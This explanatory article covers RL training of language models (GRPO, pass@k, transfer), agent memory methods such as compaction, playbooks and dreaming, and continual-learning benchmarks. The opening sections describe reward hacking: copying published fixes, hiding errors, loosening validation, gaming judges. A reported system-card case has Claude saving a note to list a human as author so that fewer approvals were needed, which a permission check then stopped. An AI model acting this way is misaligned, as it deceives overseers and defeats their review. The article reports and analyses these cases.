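Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned the reward more likely, including *reward hacking*, in which a model passes the check without achieving its purpose, for example by finding a copy of the published fix. GRPO gives a hacked attempt the same advantage as an honest solution. If it is the only one of eight attempts to pass, its advantage is +2.65, so GRPO can reinforce cheating most strongly on the problems that are hardest to solve honestly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every programming model tested on 20 difficult tasks tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, and argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

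To guard against hacks, Xiaomi removes traces of the solution from its environments, has an agent search the environments for remaining weaknesses, and repairs them until that agent can find no more. During training, a grader sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training runs, though this figure excludes any hacks the auditors missed.

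Milder forms of reward hacking are harder to define. In training runs without a grader that read the code, Xiaomi's models increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added code in case a hidden test needed it. These changes can help a patch pass its tests while making the project worse. METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass, and such changes may be one reason. Xiaomi's grader now compares the passing patches in a group and gives more credit to the better ones. The resulting models tended to write smaller patches that were easier to maintain.

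Replacing the automatic check with a model's judgement creates another way to score well without doing the task well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. If the judge is biased towards long answers, for example, a model can raise its score by writing more instead of writing better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this with a second, stronger judge that plays no part in the training. The two judges' scores diverged, which suggests that the model was learning to score well with its own judge in particular. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote lengthy evaluations of their own answers that misled the grader.

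### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a real gain may come from a model doing more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better than their base models (the same models before this training) when k was small, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

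Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. Training then raises its success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 40%, a large improvement for anyone who wants an answer on the first try, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The trained models also tended to give solutions that the base model would readily produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a recent training run, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

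Later work shows that this decline is not inevitable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often found it in mathematics, but on a reasoning task called BoxNet, training raised one model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. However, the base model may already have had some of these strategies, because a strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

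Abdulsalam and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they knew everything their model had seen. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. Then they gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed, so it had to combine several steps into one. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts, using valid combined steps that were not in its original training. The same method worked on an existing language model that had to simplify logic circuits. But the practice problems included easier ones, which gave the model some early successes to learn from.

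Those early successes matter because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. When they added a few worked solutions from a stronger model and adjusted the difficulty of the problems during training, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. But part of this gain came from the stronger model's solutions, so it also fits Yue and colleagues' finding that models can acquire new reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher.

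Partial credit can help as well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) attributes the apparent ceiling to sparse pass-or-fail rewards. In its experiments, models rewarded for getting closer to the target learned behaviour that had seemed out of reach. *KARL* (2026), a report on agents that search for information, found that performance improved regardless of how many attempts the agents were allowed.

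Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a sensible way to reconcile these results. If a model already produces complete solutions sometimes, training makes them more common. If it can do each step but cannot combine them, training can teach the combination, as long as a complete solution sometimes turns up. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could perform every step reliably still failed to improve because they never came across a complete solution during training.

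Reinforcement learning can add abilities, but the usual recipe mostly makes existing ones more reliable. That reliability is very valuable, because few people will read 256 patches to find the one that works. The limit is more serious when an agent has to learn a new job. The agent can reach a clever fix by recombining programming techniques it knows, but it may never guess an unwritten rule about who has to approve a release.

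### How far the skill spreads

Training a model on checkable problems could also make it better at other work. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics, with its answers checked automatically. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with its answers scored by a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human preferences how to score answers.

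| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Practising mathematics helped with conversation, but much less than practising conversation did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Surprisingly, practising conversation helped with mathematics and programming almost as much as practising mathematics did. The experiment is limited because the model is tiny by current standards and another AI model judged the conversations. The base model had also shown little ability to hold a conversation, so some of the gain from practising mathematics may come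 from learning to give an orderly answer.

DeepSeek saw a similar difference in a much larger model. The last stage of training R1 added general instructions and rewards based on human preferences. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during that stage, while its score on the 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

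Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that has improved at mathematics has improved at anything else.

Developers are now building judges for work that has no automatic check. Visual design makes up 13% of the tasks in Xiaomi's training. A grader checks basics such as whether a page works and follows the request, then compares several designs for the same request and rewards the better ones. Scores on Xiaomi's own visual benchmark rose during training. Writing may be harder to judge, because *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that standard AI judges undervalue expert human writing compared with fluent prose from models.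 Training against those judges would teach a model to write worse. If judges have similar trouble recognising a useful research idea, that would help explain why METR found models so much weaker on tasks with no answer key.

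## What a system with fixed weights can carry from one task to the next

An agent's saved transcripts, notes and scripts affect its next task only if the harness loads or runs them. Their usefulness therefore depends on how much text the model can practically read and whether the right information was saved, usually by the model itself.

### How a model uses earlier text

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* lets the token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the output:

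output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / (e^(q·k₁/√d) + … + e^(q·kₙ/√d))

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The shares aᵢ add up to one. If there are only two earlier tokens and their match scores (the exponents) are 4 and 1, their shares are 95% and 5%.

Suppose an agent finds early in a session that the tests run only from the project's top folder. Much later, as it writes another test command, its queries match keys from the command that worked, and the matching values influence its next tokens. It will probably write the working command again, even though its weights haven't changed.

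In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes in-context learning as completing patterns. Internet text is full of patterns, so a model trained to predict it learns to pick up patterns from the text it is given. Karpathy also thinks the model's layers may run something like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. He recalls an experiment in which a network learned to predict the next in a series of number pairs that lay on a line, and its internal workings resembled gradient descent.

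A small example shows how attention could do this. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for the y that goes with x = 3. A learner that predicts y = wx and starts from w = 0 can take one step of gradient descent on its squared error. This gives w = η(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂), where η is the step size, so its prediction for a new x is

wx = η(y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x))

This is attention without the exponentials. The new x is the query, the old x's are the keys, and the old y's are the values. With η = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. Attention can therefore produce the same answer as a training step without changing any weights. Karpathy adds that nobody knows whether large models do this with ordinary text.

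### What it costs to keep text in view

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the model writes more, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the *KV cache*. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each key or value has 128 numbers, a figure that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives for the 3.1 version. At two bytes per number, and counting both keys and values, the cache takes

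80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

That is about 328 kilobytes for a token that averages four characters of English. A million tokens would take about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights occupy at the same precision. (Llama 3.1 accepts only 128,000 tokens, which take about 42 gigabytes.)

Patel contrasts the cache with what the weights retain from training. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits, or 0.07 bits per training token. The cache uses 35 million times as much space for each token it holds. Patel wonders whether this is why models seem so much more intelligent about what is in their context.

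Both figures in that comparison are too high. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models and found that they could memorize about 3.6 bits per weight, not 16. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at two to four. At 3.6 bits, Llama 3 70B can hold about 0.017 bits per training token. Most of the cache is also redundant, because software can recompute all of it from the text and the weights. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits. With both adjustments, the difference is still about a thousandfold.

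The difference is large enough to explain why, as Karpathy points out, a model answers questions about a book much better with the relevant chapter in its context than from the "hazy recollection" in its weights. But the comparison does not show that a model learns a thousand times more from its context than from training. The training figure is an average over a huge amount of repetitive text, and the weights retain far more than that average about a widely repeated fact. They also contain the general abilities that let a model make sense of its context. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity was full, it memorized less about individual examples and began to generalize, which is usually more valuable.

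Long contexts also slow a model down. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025), which introduces a way of compressing context into a small trained cache, estimates the effect for Llama 8B on one H100 chip. The chip can produce about 10,000 tokens a second across all its users if each has 1,024 tokens of context, but only about 130 a second if each has 128,000. Reiner Pope, who designs AI chips, told Patel that this happens because the chip has to fetch every user's cache separately, whereas users in a batch share the weights.

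Newer designs need much less memory and computation for long contexts. Llama 3 already shares each set of keys and values among eight sets of queries, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines compressed forms of attention with lower-precision storage, and at a million tokens its cache is about 2% of the size that a common design would need. The same saving on a model shaped like Llama 3 70B would reduce the cache from 328 gigabytes to about 6.6. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by sharing keys and values between layers and storing them in four bits per number. It also uses only selected parts of the context for each token, which reduces the computation needed to search a long context. A million tokens of context is becoming practical, but the agent still needs useful information to put in it.

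### Ways of saving text

Current systems have several ways to carry text beyond a single context window:

| Method | What it saves | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the session so far | Immediately, in a fresh window |
| Memory files | Instructions, corrections and lessons | At the start of a session, or when the model opens the file |
| Retrieval | Documents, transcripts or notes, with an index | When a search returns them |
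| Skills | Instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts | When the task seems to fit the skill's description |
| Playbook | A list of lessons that the system revises after each task | With every new task |

*Compaction* keeps a long session going by replacing earlier context with a summary when the window is nearly full. The model has to write the summary before it knows which details will matter, so it might record that it fixed the parser and leave out a strange warning that would have explained the next failure. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so the warning is lost unless the harness also keeps the transcript. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that if the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens, the model occasionally cuts its work short or suggests starting a new session, and recommends hiding the number.

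Memory files, such as Claude Code's project instructions and automatic notes, are the simplest way to carry something into a new session. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model can create, edit, rename and delete its own files. Anthropic recommends one lesson per file, with a summary in the first line. The model should record approaches that worked as well as corrections, explain why each mattered, and delete notes that turn out to be wrong.

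A model may fail to write the note at all. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a blog post from March 2026, describes Claude Opus playing a card game with a knowledge base it could add to. Claude was unsure when an effect called doom kills an enemy, and sometimes said so. But it never wrote the question down or tried to settle it with an experiment, so it stayed confused.

A system can also fail to read a useful note when it needs it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, gives examples of mistakes from 886 everyday uses inside the company. In one, an employee asked Claude to improve a website. Claude built its own screenshot tool, noticed that using it might disrupt the employee's video meeting, and used it anyway. It later recalled a note saying that the employee preferred a tool called Playwright and giving a method that had worked on the same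 project and machine. Playwright then captured all 34 screens in a single run.

Sometimes following a saved note causes the problem. In another of these cases, a code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Claude had saved an instruction to itself to list the human as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one. In a later session it tried to do so, and a permission check stopped it. Without the file, the bad idea would not have carried over from the earlier session. Anthropic chose its examples partly for their severity, so they don't show how often memory fails, but they do show that a system able to keep lessons can still keep bad ones.

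*Retrieval* suits collections too big to load in full. In a common version, software converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the current request and loads the closest matches. This fails when the useful passage does not resemble the request. For example, a bug that puts wrong dates on invoices may have the same cause as a midnight test failure described in an old note, but the bug report and the note have few words in common, and a search may not connect them. An agent can also search the files itself, but only if it suspects there is something to find.

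Some systems replace the running log altogether. The Decoder describes AgenticSTS, an academic project in which an agent playing *Slay the Spire 2* never reads its own chat log. For each of the hundreds of decisions in a game, the software assembles a new context from five layers of memory. This keeps the context from growing, but a detail that doesn't fit in any of the layers will not reach the model.

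*Skills* can save the most work, because a saved script runs without any reasoning by the model. They can go out of date when the project or the model changes. Skills sometimes remain useful when a team changes models, but Anthropic says that those written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. General instructions can also become a burden when the model changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models with no measurable loss on its programming evaluations. The company had found requests in which Claude received conflicting instructions about whether to write comments and documentation.

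### A playbook that the agent revises

Some methods have a model rewrite all its notes after each task, which can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, files and other applications. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

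Their own method, ACE, never lets a model rewrite everything at once. It keeps a playbook of short numbered entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. For the agent fixing bugs in tablib, an entry might give the command that runs the tests. The method gives a model three roles:

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context, and notes which entries were useful or misleading.
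2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what lessons it holds.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or revised entries.

Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook by adding new ones, updating the counts and removing near-duplicates. This keeps the model from erasing an entry about one topic while writing about another.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4% after practice on separate training tasks with known answers. Without the answers, using only signs such as whether the agent's code ran, it reached 57.2%. When the agent updated its playbook while working through the test tasks, it scored 56.1% starting with an empty playbook and 59.5% starting with one from the training tasks. A version with no Reflector and only one pass over the training tasks reached 55.1%, so most of the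 improvement came from the itemized list itself.

ACE needed 357 attempts to practice on AppWorld, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero made millions during training. The two had very different aims, but part of the difference in attempts arises because a written lesson can contain much more information than a pass-or-fail reward. The Reflector can identify that an attempt failed because the agent looked in the wrong folder, and write that down. GRPO would have to compare many attempts to arrive at the same lesson. The written lesson helps only if the Reflector is right about the cause.

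Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ACE depends critically on the quality of feedback. On a benchmark for labelling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% by itself. When ACE learned during the test and saw the correct answers afterwards, the score rose to 76.7%. Without the answers it fell to 67.3%, because misleading lessons got into the playbook. Missing feedback does not always do harm, since a second benchmark, on financial calculations, improved by 11 points even without answers. Notes avoid much of the expense of reinforcement learning, but the system still needs a way to find out whether its work was good.

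A growing playbook need not be expensive to read. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with GPT-5.1, 92% of the input tokens came from a stored cache, which cut input costs by 83%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system in which the model revises its method of keeping notes as well as the notes themselves. This system produced contexts from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens long, depending on the task, and needed about a fifth as many attempts as ACE to reach a higher accuracy in training.

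### Tidying memory between sessions

Agents that write notes while they work tend to produce duplicates, and an agent working alone cannot see which mistakes other agents repeat. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" for Managed Agents, its hosted harness (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and reorganizes the memory. It can find mistakes that several agents make, or preferences that a team shares. The developer can let it update the memory automatically or approve the changes first. Dreaming changes the memory files but not the model's weights.

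The evidence that dreaming helps comes mostly from customers. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, told Anthropic that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in tests with dreaming, partly because they remembered workarounds for particular file types. A sixfold increase could mean going from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, another customer credits the memory feature with 97% fewer errors on the first pass. Both claims are endorsements on a product's own pages and should count for much less than a controlled comparison. They are plausible where agents keep meeting the same obstacle, because a single note about a file type can help them complete many tasks they would otherwise fail.

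Dreaming can also spread errors. If one agent saves a bad workaround, only the agents that use its notes will repeat it, but a process that shares lessons across a team may pass it to every agent on the team, which is a good reason to review the changes.

### Slay the Spire with and without notes

Newer models seem to benefit more from keeping notes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test with *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through a series of acts. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, played with and without files for notes. Access to the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

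The comparison is sensible because it measures how much each model gains from notes, not just how well it plays. But Anthropic published only the ratios, without the scores or the number of games. A threefold benefit could be a gain of 30 points against 10, or of three against one. Anthropic also did not specify whether the notes carried over from one game to the next. If they did not, the test would be more about staying organized than about learning from past games, since a single game is long enough for notes to help.

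Fable 5 might have gained more because it wrote better notes, because it used them better, or because it got further and had more to write about. Giving each model the other's notes would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that the benefit of a memory system depends heavily on the model that uses it. A team's agents could therefore learn faster after a switch to a new model, even if the new model's weights are also fixed.

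### Could better notes be enough?

Some people expect longer contexts and better notes to make weight updates unnecessary for most jobs. They think an agent in a new job mainly lacks information, such as where things are, who approves what and which fixes have already failed. On this view, an agent finishing a task should write a few short notes that stay in its context and detailed documentation that it can consult when necessary. General intelligence can then come from the next model, which can use the same files.

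The quantities look manageable. Suppose an agent has a window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it adds 5,000 tokens of permanent notes a day, the other half lasts 100 days. If it mostly writes one-line pointers to its documentation and adds only 1,000 tokens a day, that space lasts 500 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks apart, so a better model would often arrive before the space ran out, and it could shorten the notes it inherited. A model that can keep several books' worth of text in view also has less need to move what it learns into long-term memory than people do, since they can keep only a handful of things in mind at once.

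Developers could also train models to write better notes. After a model finished a task, fresh copies of it would receive its notes and attempt similar tasks, along with a few unrelated ones. The reward would be the copies' combined score, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. This would make note-writing a structured task, the kind on which reinforcement learning has worked best. The idea is promising, but it would work most easily for jobs whose results a program can check.

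The main objection is that much of what an experienced worker knows is *tacit*, meaning that she can use it but can't easily put it into words. The programmer who suspects a particular module may not know why. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* notes that people giving instructions sometimes can't describe what they want either, and it advises showing Claude an example, preferably source code. In-context learning is good at picking up patterns from examples, so ten accepted patches may convey a maintainer's taste more easily than a page of rules.

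Examples take up far more room than rules, and some skills seem to need more practice than any context window could hold. Notes probably could not have improved R1-Zero at competition mathematics as much as reinforcement learning did. An agent can learn from notes which of its abilities to use and get facts that it lacks, but it is much less likely to gain an ability that takes thousands of attempts to build. How much this matters depends on the job. Fixing bugs in an unfamiliar project mostly requires applying known skills to new facts, so good notes should help a great deal. They may help less with learning to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing.

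To use stored text, an agent must also find the right note, read it and believe it every time, and each step can fail. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, a good note would affect the agent's behaviour only 73% of the times it should. The agent doesn't have to search for what training has put into its weights, but that knowledge may be vaguer than the text, as Karpathy's example of the book shows.

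Deciding whether to trust a note is the hardest of these steps to get right. Checking every note before relying on it uses up much of the time the notes should save, but an agent that never checks will follow an old workaround long after someone has fixed the original problem. Recording the reason for a lesson, as Anthropic recommends, makes it easier to decide when to check. "Don't upgrade this library" is difficult to question a year later, but if the note adds "because version 4 breaks the date parser", the agent knows exactly what to test.

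## Measuring whether a system improves with experience

An agent's score does not show whether its notes from earlier tasks helped. The agent may fix nine out of ten bugs in a new project because training made it good at fixing bugs, and it might do just as well without the notes. A score that rises from task to task is better evidence of learning, but the later tasks may be easier. A flat score does not rule out learning, because the tasks may get harder as the agent improves.

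To separate learning from skill, researchers run the same system twice on the same tasks. In the *stateful* run, the system keeps its transcripts, notes and files from one task to the next. In the *stateless* run, they erase all of this after every task.

### Gain

The *gain* on a task is the difference between the two scores:

gain = stateful score − stateless score

A bug that is hard for the system is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. The gain on the tenth bug measures how much the first nine helped, apart from some random variation.

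Raw gains are difficult to compare, because a system that starts with a high score has less room to improve. *Normalized gain* divides the gain by the room available, or *headroom*:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose the maximum score is 1 and a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.60 with it. It has gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, or 33%. A stronger system that goes from 0.70 to 0.72 has gained 0.02 out of a possible 0.30, or 7%. The stronger system is the better choice for work needed today, since it scores higher without experience than the weaker system does with it, but the weaker system learned much more from the same tasks.

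Richard Hake applied the measure earlier in education research, to the test results of about six thousand physics students. Normalized gain becomes erratic when the starting score is near the maximum. A system that goes from 0.95 to 0.97 has a normalized gain of 40%, and one that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 has −100%, although both changes could be due to chance.

### Which tasks give a system something to learn

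Continual Learning Bench, which includes the tablib bugs, has 301 tasks in six sequences, each from a different domain. Its designers could not simply put existing benchmark questions in a row, because solving one may not help a system with the next. Asawa gives competition mathematics problems as an example.

A sequence has to meet three conditions to get into the benchmark:

1. **Headroom.** The system must start well below the maximum, because it lacks knowledge that is particular to this environment and that training could not have supplied.
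2. **Shared structure.** The tasks must have something in common that the system can discover, such as the layout of a database or an opponent's habits.
3. **A learning signal.** Earlier tasks must produce evidence that helps with later ones, such as error messages or failed tests.

Two or three experts in each domain then checked that the work was realistic and that a person with a memory would get better at it.

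Some sequences meet the conditions better than others. Most of the domains use invented or disguised material, but tablib and tenacity are public projects, so a model may know their layout from training. In the disease domain, the agent never sees its scores and can learn only by noticing how the results of different studies fit together.

### A database that changes halfway through

In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 trial queries for each. A correct answer scores the fraction of those 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. A correct answer after one query therefore scores 14/15, or 0.93, and a correct answer after four scores 0.73.

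Asawa and colleagues disguised the database so that no model could know its layout in advance. Electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, for example, and a column called vrf records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent asked how many electronics purchases were verified has to find the right table and column before it can write the correct query, unless it remembers them.

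After question 20, a database migration adds a column of updated prices to the electronics table but keeps the old column. An agent that reuses its old price query will get an out-of-date answer with no error message. Other changes are easier to notice, such as a table whose name now ends in "legacy".

### How the systems did

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. In the simplest method, labeled "plain context" in the table, the model reads the full history of the sequence. In the notepad systems, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps the playbook of short entries described earlier. Claude Code and Codex each held one long conversation and compacted it as it grew.

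| System | Model | Normalized gain | Score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
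| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15 |

The score column measures every stateful system from the same starting point, the stateless score of GPT-5.4, so it reflects skill as well as learning. A system can improve a lot and still score poorly. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain in the disease domain, but its predictions were still worse than assuming average survival for every group of patients.

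Plain context did better than most of the systems designed to manage memory. In the fairest comparison, among the five systems that use GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain context on gain and cost, while Codex, ACE and the notepad did worse. A likely reason is that the sequences are fairly short. If the whole history fits in the context window, a system that selects or summarizes can only lose information. Asawa describes the sequences as medium-length and does not expect plain context to be the final answer.

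The average of 25.4% conceals large differences between domains. The totals that Asawa and colleagues publish for each domain give these figures for the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with plain context:

| Domain | What there is to learn | Stateless average | Stateful average | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Growth patterns across three furniture stores | 0.43 | 0.83 | 71% |
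| Database questions | Tables and data formats | 0.16 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | Which channels have transmitters, even silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | Code layout and test commands | 0.37 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Disease studies | Which traits predict survival | 0.029 (maximum 0.162) | 0.038 | 7% |
| Poker | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 2.64 (maximum 9.49) | 2.83 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the overall result, and the other five domains average only 16%. An agent can gain a lot in sales forecasting just by keeping data, because each task supplies one store's sales for the past year and older records are no longer available. Similarly, in radio monitoring, an agent without earlier scans cannot know about a transmitter that is silent today. Poker and the disease studies depend more on inferring a hidden pattern from indirect evidence, and there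 the system hardly improved. Current agents may therefore be much better at keeping records than at drawing conclusions from them, although six domains are limited evidence.

Experience can also make a system perform worse. Five of the twelve systems won less at poker with experience than without it. The worst case was Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, which won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh and 115 when it kept notes.

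### Small gains on the tablib and tenacity bugs

In the bug-fixing domain, a fix scores higher if the agent submits it in fewer steps, with a limit of 40. The median gain from experience across the twelve systems was about 0.7 points in total over the 19 bugs, equivalent to submitting each fix a step and a half sooner. Mem0 gained the most, about 3 points, or six steps per bug. Four systems did worse with experience.

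Even the positive gains are uncertain. Asawa and colleagues ran most stateful systems five times but the stateless version of each only once, and their margins of error do not account for chance variation in that run. The five systems that use GPT-5.4 scored between 8.1 and 10.0 points without experience. This 1.9-point spread is larger than ten of the twelve gains, though some of it may come from differences between the harnesses.

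An agent could be good at learning a codebase and still show only a small gain here. A strong model can find the right file in an unfamiliar project with a few searches, so remembering its location saves only a few steps. The benchmark also measures how quickly an agent produces a patch that passes the tests, which leaves out much of what the programmer learned by her tenth bug, such as the maintainers' taste.

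The maximum score is also unreachable in some domains, which makes every system look like a worse learner than it is. A perfect score requires fixing every bug in a single step without first looking at the code in the bug-fixing domain, and answering questions about the database's contents without running a query in the database domain. If one query per question is the real minimum, Claude Code's gain on the database, the best of any system, rises from 44% to 48%. Asawa and colleagues are still working on human scores for some of the tasks. Until those exist, we can't tell how much of the headroom a good human learner would gain.

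### Losing a constraint and refusing a lesson

A system that gains little may be forgetting old knowledge or failing to take in new knowledge. To tell these apart, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain at the points where the environment changes, such as the migration or the arrival of a new poker opponent. *Stability* is the part of the gain that comes from the first task in each new situation, when the system has only older experience to use. *Plasticity* is the part that comes from all the other tasks. In symbols,

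stability = (share of tasks that open a new situation) × (average gain on those tasks) / headroom

and plasticity has the same form for the remaining tasks, so the two add up to the normalized gain.

Suppose a hypothetical agent averages 0.20 on the database questions without experience, leaving a headroom of 0.80. Questions 1 and 21 are the first questions in the two situations. The agent gains nothing on question 1, because it has no experience yet, and 0.40 on question 21, for an average gain of 0.20. Its stability is therefore 2/40 × 0.20 / 0.80, or about 1%. If it gains an average of 0.25 on the other 38 questions, its plasticity is 38/40 × 0.25 / 0.80, or about 30%.

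The stability figure is tiny because so few questions count towards it, even though the agent did very well straight after the migration. Plasticity includes some ordinary remembering, such as using a column name from question 3 on question 15. The split is therefore most useful for comparing systems on the same sequences. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability, which suggests most of what they learned was useful only until the situation changed.

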